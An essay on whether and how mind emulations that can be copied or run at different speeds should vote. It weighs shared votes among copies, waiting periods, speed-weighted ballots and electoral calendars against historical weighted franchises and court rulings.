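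If emulations think and feel as humans do, a law that gave votes only to biological humans would be hard to reconcile with the substrate principle, though neither principle mentions votes. A ten-year-old and a foreign tourist have full moral status but can't vote in a general election. Bostrom and Shulman say that beings with the same moral status may deserve different treatment, for instance because their interests differ or for overriding practical reasons. They also note that some theories of moral status would allow exceptions to the substrate principle. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren, for example, thought a being's relationships can raise its status.

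The principles rule out treating copies as lesser beings, but they allow a different voting rule if there is a good enough reason. Preventing people from manufacturing votes is a good reason. For each proposal, we have to ask whether it would prevent this, and whether the people it affects would have a fair complaint.

### Sharing a vote with copies

A participant in *Ideas wanted* described how a shared vote could work. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy of themselves divides their voting power with the copy, so the total never changes. If copies start with the original person's political opinions, copying has no effect on an election until somebody changes their mind. In the example state, the emulations would have about 1% of the vote whether there were 10,000 of them or 10 billion.

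When copies make further copies, the simplest rule is that each member of the clan can divide only their own share of the vote. Suppose that an emulation called Ada makes a copy called Bea, and each has half a vote. If Bea then makes a copy called Cleo, Bea and Cleo have a quarter each and Ada keeps her half. Giving all three a third may seem fairer, since they share an original, but it would bring back vote manufacture inside the clan. Bea could make another 997 copies, bringing the clan to 1,000 members, and Ada would be left with a thousandth of a vote while Bea and the copies descended from her had the rest.

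Temporary workers cause a different problem. Suppose Ada runs at 1,000 times human speed, makes one spur each subjective day and gives it half of her remaining voting power. If a spur's share disappears when the spur ends, Ada will have less than a thousandth of a vote after ten subjective days, which is about 14 minutes of calendar time. The share could return to Ada instead, but this would give her a small incentive to end her copies. It might be better to give very short-lived copies no share, but the state would then have to set a minimum lifespan for receiving one.

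People can agree to the shared vote before it affects them, which is an important advantage over most restrictions on voting. If Ada knows the rule when she chooses to make Bea, both of them will remember accepting it. A child can't give this kind of consent before it is born. The rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because the state can issue each vote once and let its holder divide it. The state doesn't need to know how fast anyone runs, and hidden copies don't add votes.

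The human test gives mixed results. Imagine a woman steps into a duplicating machine and two women step out. Most people would probably want them to share a vote in next week's election. Forty years later, they might have different careers, families and politics, and it would be much harder to justify giving each half a vote. If one of them had a daughter, the daughter would get a full vote at 18, twice as much as her mother.

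In a large population, the same rule could amount to minority rule. Suppose the emulations split, for ordinary reasons, into ten million human-speed copies who then lead separate lives. The one million humans would still cast 99% of the votes. Each copy would have a thousandth of a human's vote, and would have a good case that the state was treating it as inferior because of how it came into existence. Meanwhile, every child born to human parents would add a full vote to the human side.

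It is reasonable to treat copying differently from childbirth, because children take years to raise and their parents can't be sure how they will vote. But this justifies a smaller vote for copies only while they are cheap and quick to make and their politics are predictable, so it doesn't apply to a copy who has lived a separate life for decades.

The shared vote also does little about minds that aren't copies of a citizen. A company that designs a new mind has no vote to share with it. Denying the mind a vote would create a class of people permanently without political rights, but giving it a full vote would let the company manufacture voters. For altered copies, which fall somewhere in between, lawmakers would have to decide how many changes turn Ada's copy into a new person, and anyone who wanted more votes would then make that many changes.

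### Making copies wait

Another proposal in the thread was to give new copies the vote after a moderate period, once they had diverged from their originals. The participant who suggested it pointed out that we already make children wait 18 years to vote, even though their parents are free to teach them their values.

Such a rule must specify whether it counts subjective or calendar years. At 1,000 times human speed, 18 subjective years take about six and a half calendar days. Suppose the emulations in the example state spend a four-year term running copies fast enough to complete the wait. Their hardware provides 40 million subjective years in that time, enough to bring about 2.2 million copies to voting age. They could pause each copy when it qualified and wake them all on polling day. The emulations would then have about 69% of the vote, so an 18-year wait measured in subjective years would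 still let them create a majority within one term.

Counting calendar years would be no better in the long run. A copy could spend the 18 years paused in storage, then wake and vote as its original would have voted when it made the copy. But a copy that ran at 1,000 times human speed would wait 18,000 subjective years to vote. The law could require both 18 calendar years and 18 subjective years, which would exclude copies that had only been stored, but after the first 18 calendar years the emulations could still bring 2.2 million copies to voting age in every term.

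A waiting period for new copies is useful only if the copies diverge. Someone in the thread objected that emulations could be designed not to diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favor this because loyal copies would help their makers win. The reply was that a wait would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging right after. A wait of one full term would do that, but a patient clan could plan further ahead.

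The state could instead test whether a copy had changed enough. The participant who proposed the waiting period thought a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to cheat. Another suggested waiting until copies could be shown to have absorbed the values of the wider population, although it isn't clear how seriously they meant it. One objection was that a mind could fake those values. Another was that a government that requires new citizens to differ from their makers so that they will vote differently might as well skip elections and set the policy itself. The second objection seems decisive, because a test of political values would give the government a say in who could vote against it.

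Shulman and Bostrom's test also weakens the comparison with children. Children wait because they are immature, whereas a duplicate of a 40-year-old would remember 40 years of life and perhaps several elections. A closer parallel is the rule that immigrants must live in a country for some years before becoming citizens, which many people accept. But an immigrant may still have a vote in the country they left, while a copy would have none anywhere. The copy could reasonably ask why it had to wait when its equally qualified original did not. As someone in the thread pointed out, an emulation about to be copied has no reason to care more about one of the resulting minds than the other.

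A better version would combine the wait with the shared vote. A copy would start with its share, which would slowly grow to a full vote. Nobody would lose all political power by being copied, and old copies wouldn't be left with only part of a vote forever. But clans could still slowly gain votes by making copies, so the state would still need some limit on the number of copies.

### Discounting similar voters

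People discussing emulation online have also proposed giving less weight to voters who resemble one another. One way to measure resemblance is data compression, since a computer can store 1,000 nearly identical minds as one full mind and a list of small differences. If the compressed file were only 1.2 times as large as the file for one mind, the state could give the whole group 1.2 votes. A group of 1,000 unrelated people would compress much less and so get far more votes. The discount could also apply to newly designed minds, which the shared vote mostly does not cover. Copies would gain weight as they grew less alike.

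Whether every citizen should have one vote depends on what elections are for. Sebo distinguishes between collecting diverse perspectives to find the truth and counting preferences because they ought to decide the outcome. Suppose that 1,001 voters each have a 60% chance of recognising the better candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will almost certainly choose correctly. If the voters are copies who reason identically, the majority has the same 60% chance as one voter, so the other 1,000 ballots add no information. But if elections are for counting preferences, those ballots still count because each records what another citizen wants. Sebo says that on our current understanding of democracy, it would not matter that many minds had reasoned identically, although we might worry about the tyranny of the majority.

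Elections do some of both, but existing democracies don't discount the votes of people who agree. Identical twins have two votes, and so does a couple who have held the same opinions for 50 years of marriage. Few people would accept a law that took away part of a twin's vote, so the discount does badly on the human test unless it applies only to people whom somebody deliberately made alike. In that case, the state has to investigate where each mind came from, and it might as well use the shared vote.

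The discount would also be easy to evade. A clan could keep its members' political opinions fixed and randomly change traits that don't affect how they vote, such as their favourite colours or childhood memories. The compression program would then rate the copies as more diverse, but they would still vote together. The state could try to compare only the politically relevant parts of each mind, but it would then be reading citizens' political opinions before they voted, which would end the secret ballot.

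### Voters made to want something

All of these proposals take a right designed for humans and adjust it for minds that can be copied. A critic on LessWrong thought Bostrom and Shulman's whole list of propositions relied too much on this method. In the critic's view, they had tried to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without recognising how badly its concepts might fit minds whose makers choose their desires, so saying that human rights would need "adaptation" was a considerable understatement.

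The critic gave the example of a Senate campaign that trains AI systems to argue for its candidate on social media. The candidate loses, but the systems keep going, and now want people to fund time travel research so that voters can support the candidate in past elections. If the systems matter morally, silencing them might be worse than silencing a human, because they were made solely to argue for the candidate. The critic thought the mistake was to create minds that wanted something we didn't want to happen, and that freedom of speech was the wrong way to approach the dilemma.

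This is a strong objection to giving votes to minds built to support a party. Neither a full vote nor a thousandth of one seems right for them, since their opinions are their manufacturer's. Limits on creating such minds deal with the problem before there is a mind whose interests a state would have to respect or override. One of the list's authors replied that reasoning by analogy probably does work poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

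The objection is weaker against emulations, which have human memories and motives and would resent exclusion for the same reasons humans do. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar distinction when they warn that their principles must be applied carefully to minds that aren't exact duplicates of a human one. Hanson also assumes that emulations will be hard to redesign, beyond a few tweaks. But a party could create votes without redesigning anyone, by paying for a million copies of the emulation among its members that is least likely to change its mind.

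## Could votes be weighted by subjective time?

Suppose each vote counted in proportion to the voter's speed. A party that paid for a million human-speed copies of one loyal emulation would get no more voting power than if it had spent the same money running that emulation a million times faster, so election officials wouldn't have to track who had copied whom. But they would have to know how fast every citizen's mind was running, and biological humans could lose most of their influence.

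### Where the idea comes from

Hanson judges that among emulations "speed-weighted voting seems feasible, although it requires intrusive monitoring". In the book's *Introduction* he is slightly more cautious and writes only that it may work. He is forecasting rather than recommending, since his main aim is to foresee what will happen. By "feasible" he seems to mean that a society of emulations could make the rule work, whether or not it would be fair.

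Hanson forecasts a society in which humans live far from the emulations' cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, and he mostly leaves them aside. He expects the emulations' society to be less democratic than ours and not to rely heavily on elections. He thinks some clans and cities might instead choose policies through decision markets, where speculators bet on what each policy would achieve. A state in which humans and emulations elect one government has a harder problem than the one he addresses.

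In a 2016 forum thread, *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, a poster asked how an uploaded mind could organise copies of itself to make the most accurate predictions. One of the poster's ideas was "One subjective year, one vote", which would give a copy running twice as fast as another twice as many votes. Other ideas included giving each copy one vote, letting an earlier copy overrule a later one, and having the copies bet against one another in their own currency. Someone replied that the group could weight each copy's prediction by its past accuracy, with different weights for different kinds of question.

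For a group that only wants correct answers, the reply is better than the slogan, because a fast copy might spend its extra time thinking about something else. But an election also determines whose interests the government will serve, and a record of good predictions can't settle that. Applying the slogan to citizens therefore needs another justification, and the most practical one is that the slogan removes the reward for splitting.

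### Why proportional weights resist splitting

A short calculation, which uses Hanson's estimate of cost but doesn't come from his book, shows why. Suppose the state gives *w(s)* votes to a mind with speed factor *s*, and the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed. For the price of one mind at speed *s*, a clan can run *n* copies at speed *s*/*n*. The clan has the same number of votes either way only if

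*w(s) = n × w(s/n)*

for every speed and every number of copies. If we set *s* equal to *n*, we get *w(n) = n × w(1)*, so a mind at 1,000 times human speed must have 1,000 times a biological human's votes. If we set *s* to 1, we get *w(1/n) = w(1)/n*, so a mind at a thousandth of human speed must have a thousandth of a vote for each vote a human has. Speeds in between work the same way. A mind at 3.5 times human speed is half of one at 7, so it must have 3.5 times a human's votes. As long as extra speed never reduces a citizen's votes, the only rule that fits is

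*w(s) = k × s*

where *k* is the number of votes a biological human has.

If votes grew faster than speed, emulations would have less reason to split into slower copies but more reason to pool their computing power. For example, if votes grew with the square of speed, two human-speed emulations could pause one and run the other twice as fast, giving them four votes instead of two. If votes grew more slowly than speed, splitting would be rewarded. Under a square-root rule, an emulation that split into *n* copies, each running at 1/*n* of the original speed, would have √*n* times as many votes, or about 32 times as many with 1,000 copies.

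The table applies three weights to the state with 1,000,000 biological humans and 10,000 emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. Total hardware is the same in every column.

| Weight | Votes per fast emulation | Emulations' share if nobody splits | Share if each splits into 1,000 copies at human speed | Share if each splits into a million copies at a thousandth of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
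| Equal | 1 | 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| Square root of speed | about 32 | 24% | 91% | 99.7% |
| Proportional to speed | 1,000 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Under proportional weights, emulations can't gain votes by splitting, but 1% of the citizens get 91% of the votes. Square-root weights seem a reasonable compromise only if emulations don't copy themselves. If they do, these weights are hardly better for humans than equal votes. If the state can't control copying, determined emulations would end up with at least 91% of the votes under every scheme in the table.

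A cap on votes has the same problem. If nobody could have more than ten votes, the emulations would start with about 9% of the total. But each could split into 100 copies running at ten times human speed. Every copy would get ten votes, and the emulations would again have 91%.

Weighting votes in proportion to speed also wouldn't stop new hardware from diluting the human vote. In the *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that the emulation economy might double roughly every month, mostly because there would be more emulations. If the hardware running emulations in the example state doubled every month, the humans' share of a speed-weighted vote would fall from 9% to about 0.6% in four months and to 0.002% in a year, without any emulation acting dishonestly.

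The calculation also depends on cost being exactly proportional to speed. Shulman and Bostrom expect cost to rise more steeply than that near the limits of technology. Suppose that running one emulation at a million times human speed cost as much as running two million copies at human speed. A clan could then double its votes by replacing the fast emulation with the copies. To remove the reward for splitting completely, the state would have to weight each vote by the cost of running the voter. That would mean one vote per dollar of computing, which is much harder to defend than one vote per subjective year.

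### Square roots and the European Union

The square-root weight comes from the statistician Lionel Penrose. Plurality's *⿻ Voting* explains his argument that giving a party with twice the stake in a decision twice the votes usually gives it more than twice the power. When 10,000 people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out and the typical margin is only about 100, but one person with 10,000 votes casts them all the same way. Penrose therefore proposed that votes grow with the square root of the stake.

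There is a good argument for giving fast citizens less than proportional weight. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed is still one mind, so if it had 1,000 votes, it would cast them all the same way. To give it roughly the influence of 1,000 people who decide independently, the state should give it about 32 votes, the square root of 1,000.

However, Plurality warns that the rule is ideal only if voters are independent of one another. Hanson's clans would not be, and biological humans aren't either. If the million humans in the example decided by tossing coins, the two leading candidates would nearly always finish within 3,000 votes of each other, and 10,000 emulations voting together would decide every election with one vote each. Real elections are rarely so close, because people who share a job, a religion or a newspaper tend to vote alike. So although a square-root weight may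 be a sensible compromise, it doesn't measure anyone's power exactly.

The European Parliament uses a similar compromise, called degressive proportionality, under which larger countries have more seats but fewer seats per person. Germany has roughly 150 times as many people as Malta but 16 times as many seats (96 compared with six). A strict square-root rule would give Germany about 12 times as many.

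If Germany could turn itself into 150 countries the size of Malta, with six seats each, it would have 900 seats in the European Parliament, which currently has 720. This is not a practical worry because countries are very hard to split and the existing members must approve each new one. An emulation, however, could split itself into copies in an afternoon without anyone's approval. The European rule works because the Union controls who counts as a member, and a state with emulations would need similar control over copying.

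Another gentle option is quadratic voting, which according to Plurality the Colorado State Legislature uses to set spending priorities. Each voter gets a limited number of credits to spread over several issues, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. If credits were proportional to speed, an emulation with 1,000 credits could cast 31 votes on one issue or ten votes on each of ten issues. It could save its credits for questions where speed matters, such as how long a permit takes. But 1,000 copies with one credit each could cast 1,000 votes on a single issue, so quadratic voting also needs controls on copying.

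Adding two kinds of vote together would give gentle weights that don't reward splitting. Each original person would have one vote, shared with any copies, and each mind would have a small extra vote proportional to its speed. If the extra vote were 0.03 times the speed factor, a biological human would have 1.03 votes and an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would have 31. The emulations in the example would have about 23% of the total, almost the same as with square-root weights, and splitting wouldn't change it. But the state would have to record every copy and measure every mind's speed, and the emulations' share would still rise as they bought more hardware.

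### Whose clock would the state trust?

A biological human's speed is always 1, but an emulation's speed depends on a machine that somebody controls. The emulation's own report of its speed is unreliable. It could lie, and it might not know its speed, because whoever runs the machine can change the clocks it sees.

Officials could count the rounds of updates the brain model completes, usually 10,000 per subjective second. But some models might use longer steps and need fewer rounds, and a dishonest operator could add rounds that do nothing. Electricity use would be an unreliable measure too. Hanson expects many emulations to run on reversible hardware, which saves energy by running some of its computation backwards. Two emulations could therefore live at the same speed but use very different amounts of power, and a simple counter might include the backward steps.

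An inspector would probably have to look at the running mind, which explains why Hanson calls the monitoring intrusive. He suggests a way to make such inspections more private. Two emulations who don't trust each other can each put a temporary copy of themselves into the same sealed computer, which he calls a safe. The copies share whatever they like, but only a single yes or no comes out. A voter's copy could show an inspector's copy the full records of the voter's machine, and the inspector would learn only whether the claimed speed was correct.

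This seems a good way to protect secrets if both sides trust the safe. It has limited use as a meter, because a citizen could change speed as soon as the inspection ended. The state would have to inspect every non-biological citizen continuously, or often and without warning.

Even if the state measured subjective time honestly, anyone able to slow citizens down could reduce their voting power. An employer that owned its workers' hardware could run them at a tenth of their usual speed while the state was measuring, and they would lose 90% of their votes. A government could do the same by raising the price of electricity in a district that supported the opposition. Under the equal vote, slowing a citizen down may leave them less time to think about the election, but it doesn't make their ballot count for less.

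The secret ballot would also need new protection. If a ballot carried a weight of 1,013, anyone who knew which emulation ran at 1,013 times human speed would know whose it was. The state could use cryptography to add up the weighted votes without revealing individual votes, or it could group speeds into bands. Hanson expects speeds to clump anyway, with each clump about eight times faster than the one below, so bands might feel natural.

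Bands would make splitting worthwhile again, though. Suppose everyone between 512 and 4,096 times human speed had 512 votes. An emulation running at 4,000 could split into seven copies running at 571, and the seven would have 3,584 votes between them.

### Speeding up for polling day

If the state measured speed only on polling day, citizens would have a reason to run slower beforehand and faster that day. Take an emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed. If it ran 1% slower for a four-year term, it would save enough to run at about 350,000 times human speed for one hour. If officials measured its speed during that hour, it would get about 350 times its usual votes.

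Emulations could not all gain votes by speeding up at once, because they would be competing to rent the same computers. The price would rise, and the extra votes would go to the clans that could pay most. Most clans might spend heavily and end up with about the same share of votes they started with. An emulation with no savings would lose influence to all of them.

A better method would count all the subjective time each citizen had lived since the last election. An emulation that ran extremely fast for an hour would then only regain the subjective time it had given up to pay for that hour. This is also what "one subjective year, one vote" literally means. After a four-year term, a biological human would have four votes, and an emulation that had run at 1,000 times human speed throughout would have 4,000.

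If the emulation split on the night before the election, every copy would remember 4,000 subjective years of the term. The copies would have to divide those years between them, or splitting would multiply votes again. The state also has to decide how to count spurs, the temporary copies that make up most emulations at any one time in Hanson's forecast. Spurs that no longer exist by polling day would have lived much of the term. If their time didn't count, a clan would lose votes by working in the cheapest way. The simplest answer is to add a spur's time to the total of the emulation that made it, which fits Hanson's expectation that emulations will think of a spur's end as a part of their lives they chose not to remember.

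A more serious difficulty is that past speed measures how long somebody lived under the old government, while the election chooses a new one. An emulation might work at 1,000 times human speed for a four-year term, vote, and then retire to a thousandth of human speed. It would cast 4,000 votes on a new term that it would experience as 35 hours. A week-old emulation that had also run at 1,000 times human speed would have about 19 votes, even if it planned to keep that speed for the whole new term.

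The state could instead ask citizens how fast they expected to run and let them vote on that basis, but they would all have a reason to exaggerate. The state might make emulations pay for their hardware in advance as proof, but a poor emulation couldn't do this even if it was telling the truth. Alternatively, the state could take votes away at the next election from anyone who had run slower than promised. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for what their members do, so a clan could lose votes in place of a member who had since ended. But by then the extra votes might already have put a government in power, and that government could cancel the penalty.

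Past speed is the more workable measure because officials can check it. But it fits worst with the argument that people's votes should be proportional to what they stand to gain or lose, since that argument is about the coming term.

### Citizens who slow down or stop

A proportional rule would give very slow citizens almost no voting power. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a biological human's vote and a millionth of the vote of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

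A supporter of subjective time might accept this, since the retiree will hardly notice the next four years. But slow retirees have a lot to lose over the long run. Hanson points out that they can live indefinitely, and that their main danger is the collapse of the civilisation running them. A retiree hoping for another 50 subjective years at a thousandth of human speed needs the state to keep its computers running for 50,000 calendar years. Few citizens have a stronger interest in stable government, yet weighting votes by present speed would give that interest almost no influence.

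A paused emulation would have no votes. If it had chosen to pause, it might not mind, since it couldn't fill in a ballot anyway. It would have a much stronger complaint if somebody else had paused it. A government could disenfranchise its opponents by pausing them on some pretext until after the election, and the result would be valid under the voting rule. Counting subjective time over the whole term would protect a person paused for a week, but not a prisoner paused for all four years.

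A minimum of one vote per citizen would protect slow citizens, but it would reward splitting even more than the square root does. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed could become a million copies at a thousandth of human speed, each with the minimum vote. To prevent this, the state would have to make copies share a single minimum vote, as in the combined rule above. A retiree who had never been copied would then have about one vote instead of a thousandth of one, and a paused citizen would have the same protection if somebody could cast the vote for them.

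### Does the rule sell votes to the rich?

One participant in *Ideas wanted* objected that letting people buy speed would give rich people more power. Another conceded the point but doubted that speed would be the cheapest way to turn money into political influence. Rich people already have plenty of ways to do that, so a more expensive one wouldn't make much difference.

This reply isn't very convincing. A donor who pays for advertising still has to persuade voters, who can ignore it, while someone who pays for speed gets the votes directly. The votes might not even cost anything extra, because a faster emulation can do more work in a calendar day. A clan that already runs its managers fast for business reasons would get their extra votes for free.

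In Hanson's forecast, most emulations earn barely enough to exist, while bosses and software engineers run faster than other workers. If votes were weighted by subjective time, a manager one speed clump above the staff would have about eight votes for each worker's one. Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status and describes the clumps as a class system, so a constitution that weighted votes by speed would give members of the higher classes more votes each.

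If votes were weighted by subjective time, citizens could gain votes by buying speed, which is in one way worse than buying votes from other people. Hanson (2015), in *Trade quarks, not votes*, asks what would happen if people could save their votes for a later election, trade them or sell them for cash. A buyer in that market needs a willing seller, who gets paid. A citizen who buys speed creates new votes, which make everyone else's count for less without their agreement or any payment.

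Companies accept one vote per share because shareholders mostly share the goal of making the company money. Even so, Plurality describes a "51% attack", in which someone buys just over half of a company and loots the assets that belong to the other shareholders. If votes were proportional to subjective time, a group that accounted for just over half of the state's subjective time could vote to take everyone else's property. This would be particularly dangerous for humans who had retired on their investments.

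### Earlier weighted franchises

Prussia weighted votes by wealth from the middle of the nineteenth century until 1918. Its three-class franchise ranked the voters in each district by how much direct tax they paid. The largest taxpayers, who together paid the first third of the tax, formed the first class, those who paid the next third formed the second, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the members of parliament.

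In 1849 the top class contained about 4.7% of voters, the middle class 12.6% and the bottom class 82.7%. A vote in the top class was therefore worth nearly 18 votes in the bottom class. Towns used similar rules. In Essen, the steelmaker Alfred Krupp was at one time the only voter in the top class, so he chose a third of the city council by himself.

Speed-weighting would be more unequal than this. The richest Prussians, as a class, could never choose more than a third of the electors, whereas the emulations in the example would have 91% of the votes, with no cap on their share. The closest historical match for the numbers may be Rhodesia's 1970 election. According to doc.surf's *Weighted voting*, about 50,000 voters, essentially all of them white, elected 50 members of parliament. A little over 1,000 tribal chiefs elected eight more, and the rest of the population had only the last eight.

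John Stuart Mill made a more respectable case for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted every adult to have a vote, with a few exceptions such as people who couldn't read, and he wanted educated people to have more than one. He opposed giving extra votes for property, except perhaps as a temporary measure, because wealth often comes from luck. He also insisted that the poorest person must be able to earn the extra votes by showing they were qualified, and that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else.

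Proportional speed weights fail both conditions in the example state. A biological human can't earn a higher speed, and the emulations could outvote the humans ten to one. Square-root weights would meet the second condition as long as nobody split, since the emulations would have only 24% of the vote. Mill's reason for extra votes doesn't easily apply to speed. An emulation with 1,000 years to read about politics might be very well informed, but it might have spent that time writing software instead.

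Modern courts have rejected much smaller differences in voting power. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the United States Supreme Court ruled against Alabama's electoral districts, where the largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest. The court reasoned that a state that openly counted some citizens' votes two, five or ten times because of where they lived would obviously be weakening everyone else's votes, and that oversized districts did the same thing less openly. The ruling wouldn't settle a case about speed, since a supporter of weighting could argue that how long people live under a government matters more than where they live. But when a commenter in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulation at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, the proposed weight matched one the court had used as an example of obvious unfairness.

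### What a supporter could reply

A supporter of speed-weighting could answer that, unlike Prussia's system of weighting votes by money, it weights them by time lived. A man who owns 1,000 houses still lives only one life, but an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has 1,000 years of work, friendship and boredom for every year a neighbour at human speed has. The rule gives every subjective hour the same weight, whether the mind living it is rich or poor. If the same hardware had run 1,000 separate people instead, an equal vote would have given them 1,000 votes, and no one would have objected that this favoured the rich. The supporter would say that the rich can buy votes because minds have become cheap to make, and that speed-weighting merely stops people from getting more votes by running many separate minds instead of one fast one.

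I find no fault with the comparison between one fast mind and many slow ones as an argument against the equal vote. It fails against the shared vote, under which no one can buy votes by paying for speed or copies. It also assumes that political power should be shared out by subjective hours, which is a much stronger claim than that a fast life contains more of them.

People can accept that fast citizens have more at stake without weighting votes. *Proportionality in Its Place* considers an alternative in which everyone has an equal vote, but voters take account of how strongly a decision affects each person when choosing how to vote. A human voter would think about the 1,000 subjective years that an emulation might lose to a one-year ban, and would need a very good reason to support the ban. This needs no speed meters and gives nobody a reason to split. But in the example state, the emulations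 would rely on the goodwill of people who had 99% of the votes and might find the emulations' lives hard to imagine.

Speed-weighting is easier to justify in bodies with a single function. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby argue that a person's weight in a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects their interests. This counts against a fixed speed weight in general elections, but it allows one where speed largely determines how much the decisions affect each person.

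American law already has a similar exception. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Supreme Court let a California water district give landowners votes according to the value of their land, because the district had a narrow purpose and it charged its costs to the land. A board that supplied power and cooling to emulations could weight votes by speed for much the same reason. Faster members would use more of the service and pay more of the bill, and the board would have no power over anyone's liberty, property or right to vote in other elections.

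## Can one electoral calendar serve both fast and slow citizens?

If elections were four years apart, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 4,000 subjective years between them, whether its ballot counted once or 1,000 times. A state that keeps citizens of every speed in one electorate needs a common calendar of elections, terms and deadlines. Each period in that calendar would be subjectively longer for faster citizens.

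| Calendar period | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 1,000 | Speed factor 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year term | 40 years | 4,000 years | 1.5 days |
| 60-day consultation | 1.6 years | 164 years | 86 minutes |
| 12-hour polling day | 5 days | 1.4 years | 43 seconds |

A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed could miss an entire public consultation during a nap, while for the fast emulation the same consultation would last longer than any human has lived.

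Existing democracies hold elections at intervals, most people vote on the same day, and the result stands until the next election. Dennis Thompson, in *Election Time* (2004), argues that each of these practices rests on democratic values. In his view, voting at the same time matters partly because it keeps better information from making some people's choices worth more than others'. He also thinks going to the polls together shows a willingness to take part on equal terms. He is therefore wary of early voting and would limit exit poll reporting before voting ends.

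On a 12-hour polling day, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 16 months of voting. Those that voted last would have 16 months longer to think than those that voted first. Emulations could also ask one another how they had voted during that time, which would make a ban on exit polls hard to enforce. The state could fix this by opening the polls at different times for citizens of different speeds and closing them together. These emulations would then vote in the last 43 seconds, which they would experience as 12 hours.

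Very slow citizens would be harder to accommodate, because they would need the polls open for 500 days to get the same 12 hours, and many would vote on outdated information. In an interview with Sean Carroll, *Elizabeth Cohen on Time and Other Political Values*, the political scientist Elizabeth Cohen suggests that a longer voting period could let people recast their votes when new information appears. Even a slow retiree could do this, since a minute's reconsideration would take about 17 calendar hours.

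### How far apart can speeds be?

The gap between elections is a more serious problem than the length of polling day. Suppose each citizen needs at least *D* of subjective time to deliberate before a decision, and should wait at most *L* of subjective time for a chance to revise it. If elections are *T* apart on the calendar, the slowest citizen has enough time only if

*s(slow) × T ≥ D*

and the fastest citizen doesn't wait too long only if

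*s(fast) × T ≤ L*

where *s(slow)* and *s(fast)* are their speed factors. So *T* has to be at least *D/s(slow)* and at most *L/s(fast)*. Some value of *T* meets both conditions only if

*s(fast) / s(slow) ≤ L / D*

If citizens need 30 days to deliberate and should wait no more than ten years, the fastest can run at most about 120 times as fast as the slowest. The formula and numbers are only illustrative, and other reasonable people would choose different numbers.

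| Time needed to deliberate | Longest acceptable wait | Largest workable speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 years | about 3,650 |
| 7 days | 10 years | about 520 |
| 30 days | 50 years | about 610 |
| 30 days | 10 years | about 120 |
| 30 days | 4 years | about 49 |
| 90 days | 4 years | about 16 |

If a shared electoral calendar gave biological humans 30 days to deliberate, emulations running 1,000 times faster would wait 82 subjective years. Limiting that wait to ten subjective years would leave the humans less than four days. If the electorate also included retirees running at a thousandth of human speed, they would be a million times slower than the emulations, and the same limit would leave them about five subjective minutes.

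A ratio below the limit can still require an inconvenient calendar. If the fastest citizens ran at 100 times human speed, elections would have to come every 30 to 37 days. If elections came every four years, anyone faster than 2.5 times human speed would experience a wait longer than the ten-year limit. The formula also assumes that citizens can deliberate for the whole time between elections. If they could use only a tenth of it, the limit on the ratio would fall from 120 to 12.

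Some decisions also have to wait for events that fast thinking can't speed up. A state can't tell whether a new farming policy works until the crops have grown. If the evidence takes a year to arrive and nobody should wait more than ten subjective years to act on it, the fastest citizen can run at no more than ten times human speed. Faster citizens could vote again sooner, but they would have no new evidence. This limit doesn't apply to policies on matters like software licences, where fast citizens could see the results within a calendar day.

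Early emulations might cause few of these problems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that they would run at up to about five times human speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour. At that speed, holding elections every two years would keep the wait between them to ten subjective years or less. The problems would come later, if speeds diverge more widely. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson predicts that some emulations will live whole lifetimes while others are starting a single thought. If so, no plausible values of *D* and *L* would give both groups a common calendar.

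### Whose years does the law count?

A constitution also sets many time periods unrelated to election dates. In *The Political Value of Time*, Cohen (2018) examines how states use waiting periods and deadlines to grant or deny the rights of citizenship. As Iris Lim explains in her *Book Review*, Cohen considers time as clocks measure it, not as people experience it. Cohen argues that a number of years often stands in for something nobody can measure, such as consent to citizenship or penance for a crime.

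Numbers also make compromise easier. The United States requires its president to be at least 35. Cohen told Carroll that one person negotiating such a rule might think the age ensures wisdom, while another might care about property. Both can accept the number as long as neither examines too closely what it means to the other.

The compromise gets harder when people live at different speeds. An emulation of a 20-year-old, running at 1,000 times human speed, would reach a subjective age of 35 in five and a half calendar days. Someone who thinks the age rule is about experience might let it stand for president, but someone who thinks voters need years to observe a candidate's character would not. They could no longer avoid the disagreement by writing "35 years" into the constitution, because they would have to specify whether those were subjective or calendar years.

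The table suggests a clock for several common rules, according to what each period is mainly for.

| Legal period | Main purpose | Suitable clock |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum voting age | Maturity | Subjective time |
| Residence before citizenship | Knowledge of the country and ties to its people | Both |
| Term of office | Giving voters a chance to replace the office-holder | The voters' subjective time |
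| Prison sentence | Punishment and public safety | Subjective time for punishment, calendar time for safety |
| Deadline for an appeal | Time to prepare a case | The appellant's subjective time |

Voting age looks like the easiest case, although a minimum age counted in subjective years wouldn't stop anyone from making adult copies. Copying needs a separate rule, such as the shared vote.

American naturalisation law is a useful model for residence requirements. Cohen calls it a "temporal formula" because it combines years of residence with good character, English and knowledge of civic institutions. Marriage to a citizen shortens the wait, and active military service cuts it almost to zero. She thinks such a formula is less arbitrary than time alone. A state with emulations could require one calendar year and one subjective year of residence, and use tests for the other requirements. A very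 slow applicant would still need 1,000 calendar years to complete the subjective year, unless it sped up for a while.

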